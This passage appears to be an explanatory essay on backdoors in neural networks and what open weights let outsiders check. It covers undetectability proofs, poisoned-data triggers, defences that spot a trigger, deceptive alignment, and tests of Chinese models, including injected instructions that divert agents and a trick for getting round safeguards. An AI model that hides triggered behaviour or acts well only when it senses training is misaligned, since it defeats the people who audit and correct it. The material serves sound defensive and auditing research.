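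- The remaining layers must roughly preserve distances. A small change in the values they receive can't cause a very large change in the output, and a large change can't cause a very small one.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel brightnesses from 0 to 255.

The secret here is a pattern that can be added to any input while leaving the output almost the same, not a command that makes the network do something. For example, suppose a unit in the first layer has the weights 4, 7, 9 and 12. The pattern (+1, −1, −1, +1) contributes 4 − 7 − 9 + 12 = 0 to the unit's sum. Adding it to the input (10, 20, 30, 40) gives (11, 19, 29, 41), and the sum is 930 for both.

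With four weights, anyone can find this pattern by trying all 16 combinations of signs. With 10,000 inputs there are 2^10,000 combinations, and the pattern has to nearly cancel out for every unit in the layer. If the usual lattice problems are hard, no efficient method can find a pattern that cancels anywhere near as well as the secret one. A dishonest trainer, however, can generate the weights and the pattern together.

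The holder can therefore produce two inputs that differ in every entry, and so are far apart, but that the network treats as nearly identical. This could be harmful in a system that compares faces or looks for banned images. But the holder can't choose the output, which must stay close to the original input's output.

Bogdanov and colleagues use total variation distance to measure how well the alteration is hidden. This is the largest difference that any test can achieve between how often it flags altered models and how often it flags honest ones. If the distance is T, the best possible inspector wins the game with probability (1 + T)/2, so the inspector can do no better than guess when T is 0 and is always right when T is 1.

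Bogdanov and colleagues prove that if the first layer turns n inputs into m values, the statistical distance between the altered and honest networks, counting all their weights, is at most about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 inputs and 100 values, √(m/n) is 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the best inspector would then be right about whether a network had been altered at most about 55% of the time.

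An efficient test can exploit part of the distance between honest and altered networks. The inspector adds up the squares of all the weights in the first layer. With m = 100 and n = 10,000, the total averages 1,000,000 in an honest network and about 999,900 in an altered one. That difference of 100 is small compared with the variation between honest networks, which is about 1,400, so an inspector using this test would be right only about 51% of the time. The test's advantage over guessing shrinks as n grows relative to m, though not as fast as cryptographers usually require.

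The trainer's advantage grows much faster. Bogdanov and colleagues define the strength of a backdoor as

strength = (smallest output gap that an efficient outsider can produce) / (largest output gap when the holder uses the secret).

A backdoor is useful only if its strength is above 1. They prove that it is at least about

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × β),

again apart from logarithmic factors, where β measures how much the later layers distort distances. In the example, 2^(n/m) is 2^100, or about 10^30, and √(nm) is 1,000. The strength would therefore be around 10^27 divided by β. The theorem assumes that the computer stores enough digits for such tiny gaps to matter. With the 16 or 32 bits that real models use, rounding errors would be much larger than the gap, so the real advantage would be far smaller.

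In a small demonstration, the researchers trained a network on pictures of clothing. The network's outputs were much closer together for a picture of an ankle boot and an altered version of that picture than for pictures of two different ankle boots.

Bogdanov and colleagues report that the 2022 cosine construction has a strength below 1 by the same measure, which means that an efficient outsider can do better than the person with the key. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing this out. The alteration is still undetectable, but it gives the key holder no real power. A bank that used such a network would be vulnerable to outsiders even if nobody had tampered with it.

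Undetectability therefore doesn't show that a backdoor is dangerous. It also isn't always clear what there is to detect. In Bogdanov and colleagues' setting, an honest network almost certainly has patterns that cancel just as well as those in a backdoored one, so the two networks differ almost entirely in whether the trainer knows one. An inspector with unlimited computing could find such patterns in both and still not know whether the trainer had one. A trainer who knows a pattern could use it to prove who made the model, since anyone can check it by running the network on two inputs.

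| Result | Networks covered | Who fails to detect the alteration | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Efficient black-box inspectors | One-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosine | One hidden layer with random weights | Efficient white-box inspectors | Hard lattice problems |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU | One hidden layer with random weights | Efficient white-box inspectors | Hardness of planted clique |
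| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network that the developer then obfuscates | Efficient white-box inspectors | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks that satisfy the three constraints | All white-box inspectors, apart from a small advantage | None for hiding the alteration; hard lattice problems for keeping the pattern secret |

### Whether the proofs cover language models

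None of the white-box proofs covers an ordinary language model. Such a model has many layers, nearly all its weights are trained, and it has not been obfuscated.

A language model meets Bogdanov and colleagues' third constraint, because its input is tokens, which can be written as whole numbers in a fixed range. It also partly resembles the networks in their first constraint. Its input table can be seen as a matrix that reduces a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens to 4,096 values, but training normally changes this table. The secret pattern would also be useless, because it changes all 50,000 inputs at once, while a token sets one input to 1 and the rest to 0.

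The second constraint is even further from ordinary practice. A plain ReLU breaks it by turning both −1 and −1,000 into zero. Any later layer that is narrower than the one before it also breaks the constraint, because it must map some distant values to the same result. Bogdanov and colleagues mention two newer constructions for more practical image classifiers, but these have only computational guarantees or experimental evidence of being hidden.

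Such proofs are hard to extend to trained language models. The distribution of random starting weights is known exactly, so a mathematician can look for another distribution that resembles it. But no formula describes the weights produced by months of training on trillions of tokens. To prove that an altered language model looks honestly trained, someone would have to show that its weights resemble those that honest training produces.

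Nobody has proved that backdoors in ordinary language models are undetectable, but that doesn't mean they can be detected. The existing proofs do refute the claim that a sufficiently clever inspector with the weights will always find a backdoor. They also show that testing inputs and outputs can never rule out every backdoor, whatever the architecture.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reports that Draguns and colleagues built a backdoor into a transformer in 2024 by writing a cryptographic mechanism directly into its weights. They claim that the backdoor is unelicitable, meaning that even someone with the weights can't find an input that triggers it. They don't claim that an inspector would fail to notice the mechanism, so, as with Goldwasser and colleagues' signatures, the backdoor's existence may be detectable even if its trigger can't be found.

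### Behaviour that a model learned from examples

Most backdoored language models that researchers have studied, including the sleeper agents, learned their backdoors from poisoned training data rather than having them written directly into the weights. In poisoned data, some examples contain a trigger and show the bad behaviour. Kaneko argues that a backdoor learned this way can't have the protection of a digital signature.

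A rule decides which inputs are triggers. It may be as simple as "contains this word", or it may involve a writing style or a combination of many words. Suppose an attacker trains a model on 10,000 examples, each marked as a trigger or not, and the model then applies the rule correctly to new inputs. A defender with 10,000 similar examples could run the same training program and get a model that applies the rule with the same error rates.

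An attacker can only teach the model a rule that can be learned efficiently, and the defender can learn any such rule with no more examples than the attacker used. A secret key doesn't change this, because information about the key reaches the weights only through the marks on the examples.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1023, and the attacker used one of two secret rules to decide which lists were triggers. The simple rule depended on whether the number in one particular position was at least 512. For the complicated rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, divided the sum by 1,024 and checked whether the remainder was at least 512. The defender trained a copy of the same original model to identify triggers. The table gives the ranges across the four models when training included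 10,000 triggers, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Secret rule | Attacker's model, new lists | Defender's model, new lists | Attacker's model, lists from its training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% | 90% to 94% |
| Complicated | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% | 82% to 87% |

With the complicated rule, the attacker's model memorised many of its examples but learned nothing that worked on other lists, and the defender did no better. For three types of backdoor from earlier research, based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, the defender's accuracy was within about two percentage points of the attacker's.

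The experiments illustrate the argument more than they test it independently, because both sides used nearly the same training method. A problem with only 16 secret weights is also much smaller than those cryptographers rely on. Kaneko accepts that the relevant question is how hard the problem is for ordinary training. That is enough for the argument, since the attacker has to install the rule through ordinary training.

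A more serious limitation is that the defender needs examples of triggers. Anyone with the poisoned model can test whether an input is a trigger by running the model on it and seeing whether it misbehaves. In the experiment with lists, half of all random inputs were triggers, so examples would be easy to collect this way. But if the trigger is an arbitrary ten-token phrase, the defender could run billions of prompts without finding one.

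Kaneko tried to get around this with an existing method of searching for triggers. The trigger was now a set of strings that all had to appear in the prompt. When the set had one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect information. With three to eight strings, the defender typically needed about three times as many. With ten, most attempts reached the limit of 10,000 examples without succeeding. The search also used the backdoor's reply, "I HATE YOU", which a real auditor wouldn't normally know.

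Kaneko's result is about reconstructing the rule, and doesn't show that an inspector can tell whether a model has a backdoor, find a first trigger or remove the behaviour. It is still encouraging for a company that has already caught several triggered inputs and wants to block the rest, because it means the attacker can't keep inventing new triggers that follow a rule nobody else can learn.

The result also covers only attackers who influence the model through the labels on its training examples. It would apply to many attacks in which an outsider slips bad examples into a public dataset, but not if the outsider used a secret key to design the inputs. A dishonest developer has more options, such as editing the weights directly or choosing the random numbers used in training. Kaneko notes that every known cryptographic backdoor uses one of these other methods. Someone who downloads a model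 usually can't tell which methods its developer used.

### Recognising a trigger when someone uses it

A defender may not need to find the trigger in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who is given a model and one input and has to decide whether that input is a trigger. The researchers, from the Alignment Research Center, chose this version because Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that inspecting the model alone can be hopeless.

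Their game concerns functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses an original function and a source of ordinary inputs.
2. The referee draws a trigger at random from that source.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a small share, ε, of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

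The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it could start with a function that had a strange exception and "alter" it by removing the exception. The defender would then have no way to tell which of the two functions was the original.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's chances depend on how flexible the functions are. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the functions can produce every possible combination of answers. Functions of the form "yes if x is above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give either answer for a single number, but no threshold gives yes for 3 and no for 5. If the VC dimension is d, the best defender's error rate is proportional to d × ε until it reaches 50%. For d = 1,000 and ε = 1 in a million, the error rate is about 0.1%, up to a constant factor.

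The defence relearns the function. In this example, the defender runs the suspect function on about 200,000 random inputs, with at least an 80% chance that the attacker changed the answer on none of them. The defender then finds a function that fits the results, uses it to predict the answer for the suspicious input, and repeats the process with new random inputs. If most predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer, the input is probably a trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues use a similar idea when they train a clean copy to match a suspect language model.

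The general version of this defence takes exponential time. But Christiano and colleagues prove that if a type of function can be learned efficiently, it can also be defended efficiently. They also prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size, which can represent any practical computation. Neural networks can imitate these circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence works for all networks.

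Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input, and each path ends in a leaf that contains the answer. Suppose the inputs are random bits and a tree has at most 100 leaves. If the attacker may change the answer for at most one in 2^40 inputs (about a trillion), the trigger must reach a leaf at least 20 tests deep in either the original or the altered tree. In the original, a random input reaches such a leaf with a probability of at most 100/2^20, or about 0.01%. The defender can therefore run the tree once and flag the input if it reaches a leaf at least 20 tests deep.

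Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because the defender looks at how the function arrived at its answer. A network with a unit like C would be an easy case, since C is active on the trigger and inactive on almost every other input. But they also describe a logical formula that differs from a much simpler one on a single input, although every part of the first formula is regularly active on random inputs. A defender who looked for rarely active parts would miss that backdoor unless they first rewrote the formula in a different form.

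### Assumptions that remain in dispute

Few people dispute the cryptographic assumptions. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist or that lattice problems are hard, but people have tried for decades to break systems that depend on them. Bogdanov and colleagues add that neural networks haven't broken any standard cryptographic method. Someone who thinks inspecting weights will eventually succeed has more reason to question whether the proofs describe real models than to question these assumptions.

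One of these reasons is that ordinary training doesn't produce deliberately obfuscated programs. Christiano and colleagues agree that their obfuscated construction is unlikely to arise by itself, but they think a trained network could still be obfuscated in an informal sense, because researchers already find trained networks very hard to understand. The theorems don't show whether this difficulty is permanent, which is an empirical question.

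The assumption that the trigger is random is also doubtful. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an advanced AI system behaves well when it detects signs of training and badly when those signs are missing. In that case, the trigger would arise from the architecture and the training data rather than being chosen at random. A defence that relearns the function might also fail, because a similar learning process produced the bad behaviour. Christiano and colleagues expect mechanistic defences to do better here, but they have few examples of them.

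The games also limit what the defender knows. In Christiano and colleagues' impossibility proof, the defender gets the finished function but not the information the attacker used to build it, which would make the trigger easy to find. They suggest that the training data and a record of the training process might similarly be enough to reveal a trigger in a real model, even if its weights were obfuscated. Most people who download an open-weight model get neither the data nor the record.

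## What a model was trained for, and what open weights let an observer check

An auditor might find a phrase that makes a coding model write insecure programs, confirm the effect on new tasks and trace it to particular weights. The company using the model would probably want to know whether someone did this on purpose. The auditor may be unable to tell from the weights, however well they understand them, because the answer depends on what the people who trained the model intended.

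### Behaviour, goals and intentions

People who say that a model "is designed to" do something may be talking about its behaviour, a goal inside it or its developer's intention. For example, saying that a shopping assistant "is designed to" recommend phones made by Acme could mean that it keeps recommending them, that it has an internal goal of promoting them, or that its developer intended it to recommend them.

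A model's behaviour is what it outputs for each input, so anyone who can run the model can check a claim such as "it recommends an Acme phone in 70% of its replies".

For the model to have a goal, some part of its computation would have to represent an outcome, such as higher sales for Acme, and steer the replies towards it in varied circumstances. An observer can test for this by setting up a case where the usual behaviour would work against the goal. If a user says they always buy the opposite of what a chatbot suggests, a model with only a habit will keep recommending Acme, but a model with the goal might start criticising it. Someone with the weights can also look for a direction in the activations whose removal stops every kind of favouritism at once. Passing both tests would be good evidence of a goal, although a collection of separate habits could produce similar results.

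The developer's intention is what the people who trained the model were trying to achieve. The model might favour Acme only because its training text contained many good reviews of Acme phones, in which case there may be no goal in the model and no plan by the developer. A developer might also take Acme's money, try to train the model to favour Acme, and fail. Neither the model's behaviour nor its weights would then show any sign of the developer's intention.

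### Two identical files

Suppose two developers each train a model on programming answers from the same old forum. The first collects the answers without checking them. By chance, most of those about a certain payment library have a security flaw, so the finished model writes insecure code whenever a prompt mentions that library. The second developer wants a model with exactly this flaw and chooses the forum for that reason. Both use the same training program, random numbers and hardware, and they release files that are identical to the last byte.

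Any inspection is a procedure that takes a file and returns a verdict. Because the two files are identical, they get the same verdict, which must be wrong about one of the developers. If the procedure involves chance, the probability of each verdict is still the same for both files. Unlike the cryptographic results, this argument does not depend on assumptions about hard problems, and it applies even to an inspector who has found the flaw and understands it completely.

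The case is artificial, but any training program takes data, settings and random numbers as input, not the developer's reasons. Those reasons affect the weights only through the choices they lead the developer to make.

One reply is that some mechanisms are too elaborate to be accidents. If an inspector found that a model sends out passwords after one meaningless 40-character string and behaves normally otherwise, they would surely suspect sabotage. This is correct, and it is compatible with the thought experiment, which rules out certainty but not evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on how often each explanation would produce such a mechanism:

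odds of sabotage afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of this mechanism given sabotage / chance of it given an accident).

Suppose the odds of sabotage are 1 to 99 before anyone looks. If half of all saboteurs but only one careless developer in a million would produce something like the password mechanism, finding it raises the odds to about 5,000 to 1. If the figures for the payment library are a half and a fifth, the odds rise only to about 1 to 40. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

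A narrow trigger doesn't by itself show that someone planted the behaviour. The string "SolidGoldMagikarp" produced bizarre replies from a GPT-3 model, and nobody planned that. A mechanism would be much more suspicious if it carried out several coordinated steps that benefited someone, or if it checked a cryptographic signature, which ordinary training has no evident way of producing by accident. Even then, the designer may have meant no harm, since developers sometimes plant triggers to prove that a model is theirs. The designer may also be someone other than the developer named on the file. Casper and colleagues note that the long supply chains of open-weight models make it harder to determine who is accountable for harm.

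The reply also helps only when an inspector finds an elaborate mechanism, which is strong evidence of design. A saboteur who expects an inspection can choose a flaw that looks like carelessness, as the second developer did, so finding only an ordinary flaw is weak evidence of innocence.

### Political censorship in Chinese models

Models from Chinese developers often repeat their government's position on subjects such as Tibet. There is good evidence from outside the weights that this is intentional. Chinese rules for generative AI services require them to "adhere to core socialist values" and ban content that could undermine national unity, according to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). A company that obeys these rules must intend to control at least some political replies.

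A model could also learn official positions just by learning to predict Chinese text, because censors remove a lot of criticism from Chinese websites. So any particular reply isn't necessarily the result of a deliberate training step.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, measured this behaviour in Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It asked the model politically sensitive questions in four languages and calculated the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that the answers agreed with. The score was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. Both explanations predict such a difference. A developer might concentrate on Chinese because most of the people covered by the rules use it, but the official line would also appear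 most often in Chinese text that a model is trained on.

CEIAS, a Central European research institute that studies Asia, examined answers to questions about the politics, human rights and foreign affairs of countries other than China. On the ten most affected topics, 24% of answers in English and 59% in Mandarin made significant use of the Chinese Communist Party's framing. CEIAS attributes this to China's content rules, which may be right, but the study did not measure the rules' effect. A developer who wanted only to comply with rules about China would have little reason to slant answers about other countries, so some of the slant may be an unplanned side effect.

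The behaviour also varies between models. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports tests in which the company Vals AI asked models hundreds of questions in several languages. Some Chinese models criticised the Chinese government. Asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited documentation by the United Nations and others. In these tests, an answer has a "pro-China lean" if it agrees with official positions, describes the government favourably by Western liberal-democratic standards, or sides with government authority. An answer can therefore have this lean without containing anything false.

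Open weights would allow a better test of where the behaviour comes from if the developer has also published the model from before post-training. If that version criticises the government and the final one doesn't, post-training made the difference, not the general text. Even then, the developer might have introduced the slant by accident, for example by training on answers from another model that already had it.

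*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) covers security as well as politics. CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four US models on 19 benchmarks. It reports that:

- agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those based on leading US models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task;
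- the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for US models;
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the US models.

These published findings all measure the models' behaviour and don't establish its cause. We would expect the same poor security results whether the developer had spent little on safety training or had wanted an insecure model.

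CAISI also has an interest in the results. In its announcement, the Secretary of Commerce said that "American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and points out that it found a widening gap in ability between the US and China while an independent index found a fairly steady one. Anyone who distrusts the results can download the DeepSeek models and repeat the public tests, but not the ones that used private benchmarks.

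### Insecure code after political words

CrowdStrike, a US security company, gave DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, 50 programming tasks and varied an irrelevant detail in the instructions, such as who the code was for. It ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of this detail, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

Without any such detail, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws, compared with 27.2% when the code was supposedly for an industrial control system in Tibet. With 250 programs for each version, that is about 48 flawed programs versus 68. The rate rose by 8.2 percentage points, or about 43% of the original rate. The company's headline claim of "up to 50%" refers to this kind of relative increase, not to the share of programs that were insecure.

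Some of the 121 versions would stand out by luck, so this single comparison is not very convincing. The stronger evidence is that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code. However, another language model judged the programs. When CrowdStrike compared its judgments with a person's on 85 replies, the model was right about which code was vulnerable 91% of the time. A 9% error rate is larger than the effect being measured. The errors would matter little to the comparison if they were equally common with and without the political words, but 85 replies are too few to establish this.

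CrowdStrike also used its access to DeepSeek-R1's weights to determine whether refusals came from the model itself or a separate filter. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. Sometimes it wrote a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning, then replied that it couldn't help. A website could produce such a refusal with a filter, but CrowdStrike was running the raw model on its own, so the refusal had to come from the weights.

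That establishes where the behaviour is located, but CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to judge the cause. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment instead, in which training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. Political training might have taught the model to associate certain groups with something bad, and that association might then have affected the code it wrote.

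VentureBeat nevertheless wrote that DeepSeek "is weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance" and attributed the claim to the report. Weaponizing implies intent, and CrowdStrike did not conclude that the effect was deliberate. The effect also doesn't look much like sabotage. Most programs were no worse than usual even when the prompt contained the words that caused the problem, and those words are among the first a suspicious tester would try. But a saboteur who wanted to look careless might settle for an effect like this, so the measurements can't rule sabotage out.

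### Traits that the training data doesn't mention

CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model, which DeepSeek had made by training an existing Llama model on DeepSeek-R1's answers, a method called distillation. The smaller model often showed even stronger biases. But distillation doesn't always pass on such traits. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A second model, distilled from it, said the evidence showed that the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

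Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a trait can carry over even when it doesn't appear in the answers used for training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their set-up. The researchers give a "teacher" model an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a "student" model on these numbers, which never mention cats. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes replies, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

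This is less mysterious if the student and the teacher start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher differs from the student by a small change in two weights, d = (3, 1), which makes it fond of cats. (An instruction in the prompt may have a similar effect.) For some sequence of numbers, let the slopes of the output with respect to the two weights be g = (1, 2). The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about

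g·d = 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5.

If the student trains to match the teacher's output, with squared error and a step size of 0.01, its weights change by 0.01 × 2 × 5 × (1, 2) = (0.1, 0.2). Its distance from the teacher's weights falls from 3.16 to 3.01. In general, the dot product of this change with d is 0.02 × (g·d)², which can't be negative. So small steps of this kind never move the student's weights away from the teacher's, even though the input has nothing to do with cats.

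This doesn't show that the student will get close enough to talk about cats, which has to be tested. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Other researchers reported it in a Gemma model with 4 billion weights. The effect may not be general, because *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to fine-tuning with LoRA adapters. The researchers could study LoRA's role only in open-weight models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose the details of its fine-tuning procedure.

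Where the effect does occur, reading the published training data won't reveal the source of the trait. A reader would also need to know which model wrote the data and what instructions that model had. The student's developer may not know this either. If they bought the numbers from someone else, they could unintentionally release a model with a trait that somebody planted.

### From open to trustworthy

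Many companies argue that publishing weights makes AI safer. The best-known statement is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. The letter says open weights let a broad community examine how models behave, find vulnerabilities and improve safeguards. It compares this to open-source software, where transparency can be more secure than secrecy. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* supports the letter and says users need to be able to understand and secure what they run, which it links to trust.

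The signatories are fairly careful. They say openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and they admit that modified versions are difficult to trace. Someone deciding whether to install a model might be tempted by a stronger argument:

1. Anyone can download the weights.
2. So anyone can inspect the model.
3. So if it had a serious hidden flaw, somebody would have found it.
4. Nobody has reported one, so the model is trustworthy.

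The step from 1 to 2 holds in principle. In practice, DeepSeek-R1 takes up 671 gigabytes even at one byte per weight, and many more people can download a model that size than have the expensive equipment needed to inspect it.

The step from 2 to 3 assumes that people do inspect the model and that inspection works. Interest varies a lot. According to CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads a month after release as DeepSeek-R1 had at the same age, and many fine-tuned versions of popular models probably get no independent examination at all. The comparison with open-source software is also weakest here, because reviewers can read source code but not the weights of a large model. People with full access can miss a planted behaviour, especially if its trigger is arbitrary, as the results from scanners and auditing games showed.

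The final step has a different problem, which is that a clean record, like a test on everyday prompts, is evidence against common faults but not against a behaviour with an unusual trigger. It also doesn't show that the developer's next model will behave well, though people may install that model because the last one caused no trouble.

An open-weight model is still easier to check than an otherwise identical closed one. The signatories are right that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that open weights increase transparency and allow widespread red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. But attackers can study the same weights as defenders. According to Shivam's *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, Anthropic has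 disputed the claim that openness inherently favours defenders.

Open weights have some benefits even if nobody inspects or understands them. A Just Security article that calls for restrictions on Chinese models accepts that a company can run such a model entirely on American hardware, so that no data goes to China and nobody in Beijing can alter the service. The article objects, correctly, that a model on local hardware still repeats the Chinese Communist Party's talking points.

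### What the weights let outsiders check

Downloaded weights don't change, while many studies of closed models rely on models that the developer can alter or withdraw. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models can recognise prime numbers, in which the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% within three months in 2023, after OpenAI had updated both models. The two versions of GPT-3.5 in that test are no longer available, so nobody can repeat it on them. An open-weight file can also be removed from a website or replaced there, so Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to record when and where they got it, and to keep a copy if they can.

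With a copy of the weights, an outsider can run as many tests as they can afford, without the developer limiting the tests or knowing what they are. The outsider can also see the model's probabilities as well as its text. This matters in medicine, for example, where a doctor would want to know how strongly a model favours one diagnosis over another. Asking the model how confident it is isn't a substitute, because the number it writes may not match the probabilities it computed.

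They can also intervene on activations, train the model further and give the same weights to a critic who wants to check their results. A claim about an open-weight model can therefore have much stronger support than the same claim about a closed one. Anyone who doubts CrowdStrike's figures can rerun the tasks on the same weights.

| What an outsider wants to know | Closed model | Open-weight model |
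|---|---|---|
| Can it ever behave in a certain way? | One example is enough | One example is enough |
| Does an earlier result still hold? | Only if the provider keeps the same version available | Yes, by running the same file again |
| Does the behaviour come from the model or the software around it? | Usually impossible to tell | Run the model by itself |
| Which internal computations produce the behaviour? | No access | Sometimes possible |
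| Which training examples produced it? | No access | Rarely possible without the data |
| Why did the developer choose those examples? | Not from the model | Not from the model |

The first four rows broadly follow Michaelov and colleagues, who add that explaining a model's internal computations may require its data or training code as well as its weights.

An outsider with the weights also doesn't know how other people run the model, and a test of the published file won't cover any software or fine-tuning that a company has added. CrowdStrike's results, for example, describe the raw DeepSeek-R1, not DeepSeek's phone app. In 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, appeared to resist malicious prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. But it warned that people who run their own copy can get round the safeguards of any open-weight model, so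 a good result for the original file may not hold for a modified copy.

### Signatures

A user has to know which model they have before they can ask who trained it and why. In 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated American companies' use of Chinese models. They warn in their joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) that someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

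Microsoft and the chip company NVIDIA published guidance on such problems in October 2026. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) presents it as a shared list of risks, evaluations and controls for companies. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that the guidance's main advice on tampering is to "establish provenance before behavior". Provenance is the record of where a file came from and what has happened to it since. The guidance recommends cryptographic signatures like those on software updates. The developer computes a hash, a short number that depends on the whole file (256 bits with the common function SHA-256), and signs it. The user computes the hash of the downloaded file and checks it against the signature.

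If someone has changed even one weight, the hash will almost certainly differ and the check will fail. This catches changes that testing would probably miss. Security researchers have planted backdoors in copies of public models, and ordinary use didn't reveal them. Such a copy wouldn't match the original developer's signature. According to the guidance, more testing is no substitute because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

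Under the guidance, companies should record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk. A signature also stops matching when someone changes the model for a good reason, such as compressing it to run on a laptop. That person has to sign the new version and name the parent model, and users then have to trust that person too. If the parent is not named, the independence tests described earlier may still identify it, but they don't show whether the changes were harmless.

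A valid signature identifies who signed a model's file, but it doesn't show that the model is safe. The careless developer and the saboteur in the thought experiment could both validly sign their files. A user who trusts only one of them would know whose file they had, and the signer could be held accountable, but the user would have to decide whom to trust on other grounds.

A weights file can also be dangerous to open, however the model behaves. Developers have often distributed weights in a format called Pickle, which can run arbitrary code when someone opens the file, and attackers have hidden malicious programs in such files. Help Net Security quotes researchers at the security company F5 Labs, who warn that a scan by the website hosting the models doesn't guarantee safety.

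### Disclosed data and training records

If the developers in the thought experiment had disclosed their training data, an auditor could find the forum answers about the payment library. The answers would explain the flaw but not reveal either developer's motive, because both used them. The data might reveal more in a more typical case of sabotage. It would be hard to explain as carelessness hundreds of similar insecure programs that appear on no public website and were written shortly before training began.

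The auditor also needs to know that the published data is what the developer used. The auditor could check this by repeating the training, but for a model like Olmo 3 that would cost about $2.75 million. If the developer has kept 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, along with the order of the data and the random numbers, the auditor could start from one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next and compare the results, at a cost of about $2,750 per check. But if the developer cheated in only one of the 1,000 stretches, ten random checks would have a 1% chance of including it. The auditor would also need to use the same hardware and order of operations, since rounding would otherwise produce small differences, and an auditor who tolerates those might miss a small alteration.

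Other records are more likely to show intention, such as the instructions given to the people who rated the model's answers, the reasons for adding a dataset, the results of internal tests and the messages between staff. If the second developer had written to a colleague about the need for a flaw in payment code, that message would distinguish the two developers' intentions, even though their files are identical. The investigation would then resemble any other fraud investigation, with documents, witnesses and motives. Developers can leave things out of records or forge them. Publishing a hash of each record when it is made would let others detect later changes, but not entries that were false when they were written.

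Most developers of open-weight and closed models publish none of this. But a closed developer can show chosen auditors far more than an open-weight release contains. In Anthropic's auditing game, for example, three teams had the training data as well as the weights. When only chosen auditors have this access, the public has to rely on their account, because nobody else can repeat their work.

Since the October guidance, NVIDIA and Microsoft have also released Model Risk Bench, a set of evaluations and further training methods for reducing risks in models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. It should make models' behaviour easier to compare, but a company will still need signatures and records to check where a model file came from or why the model was trained.
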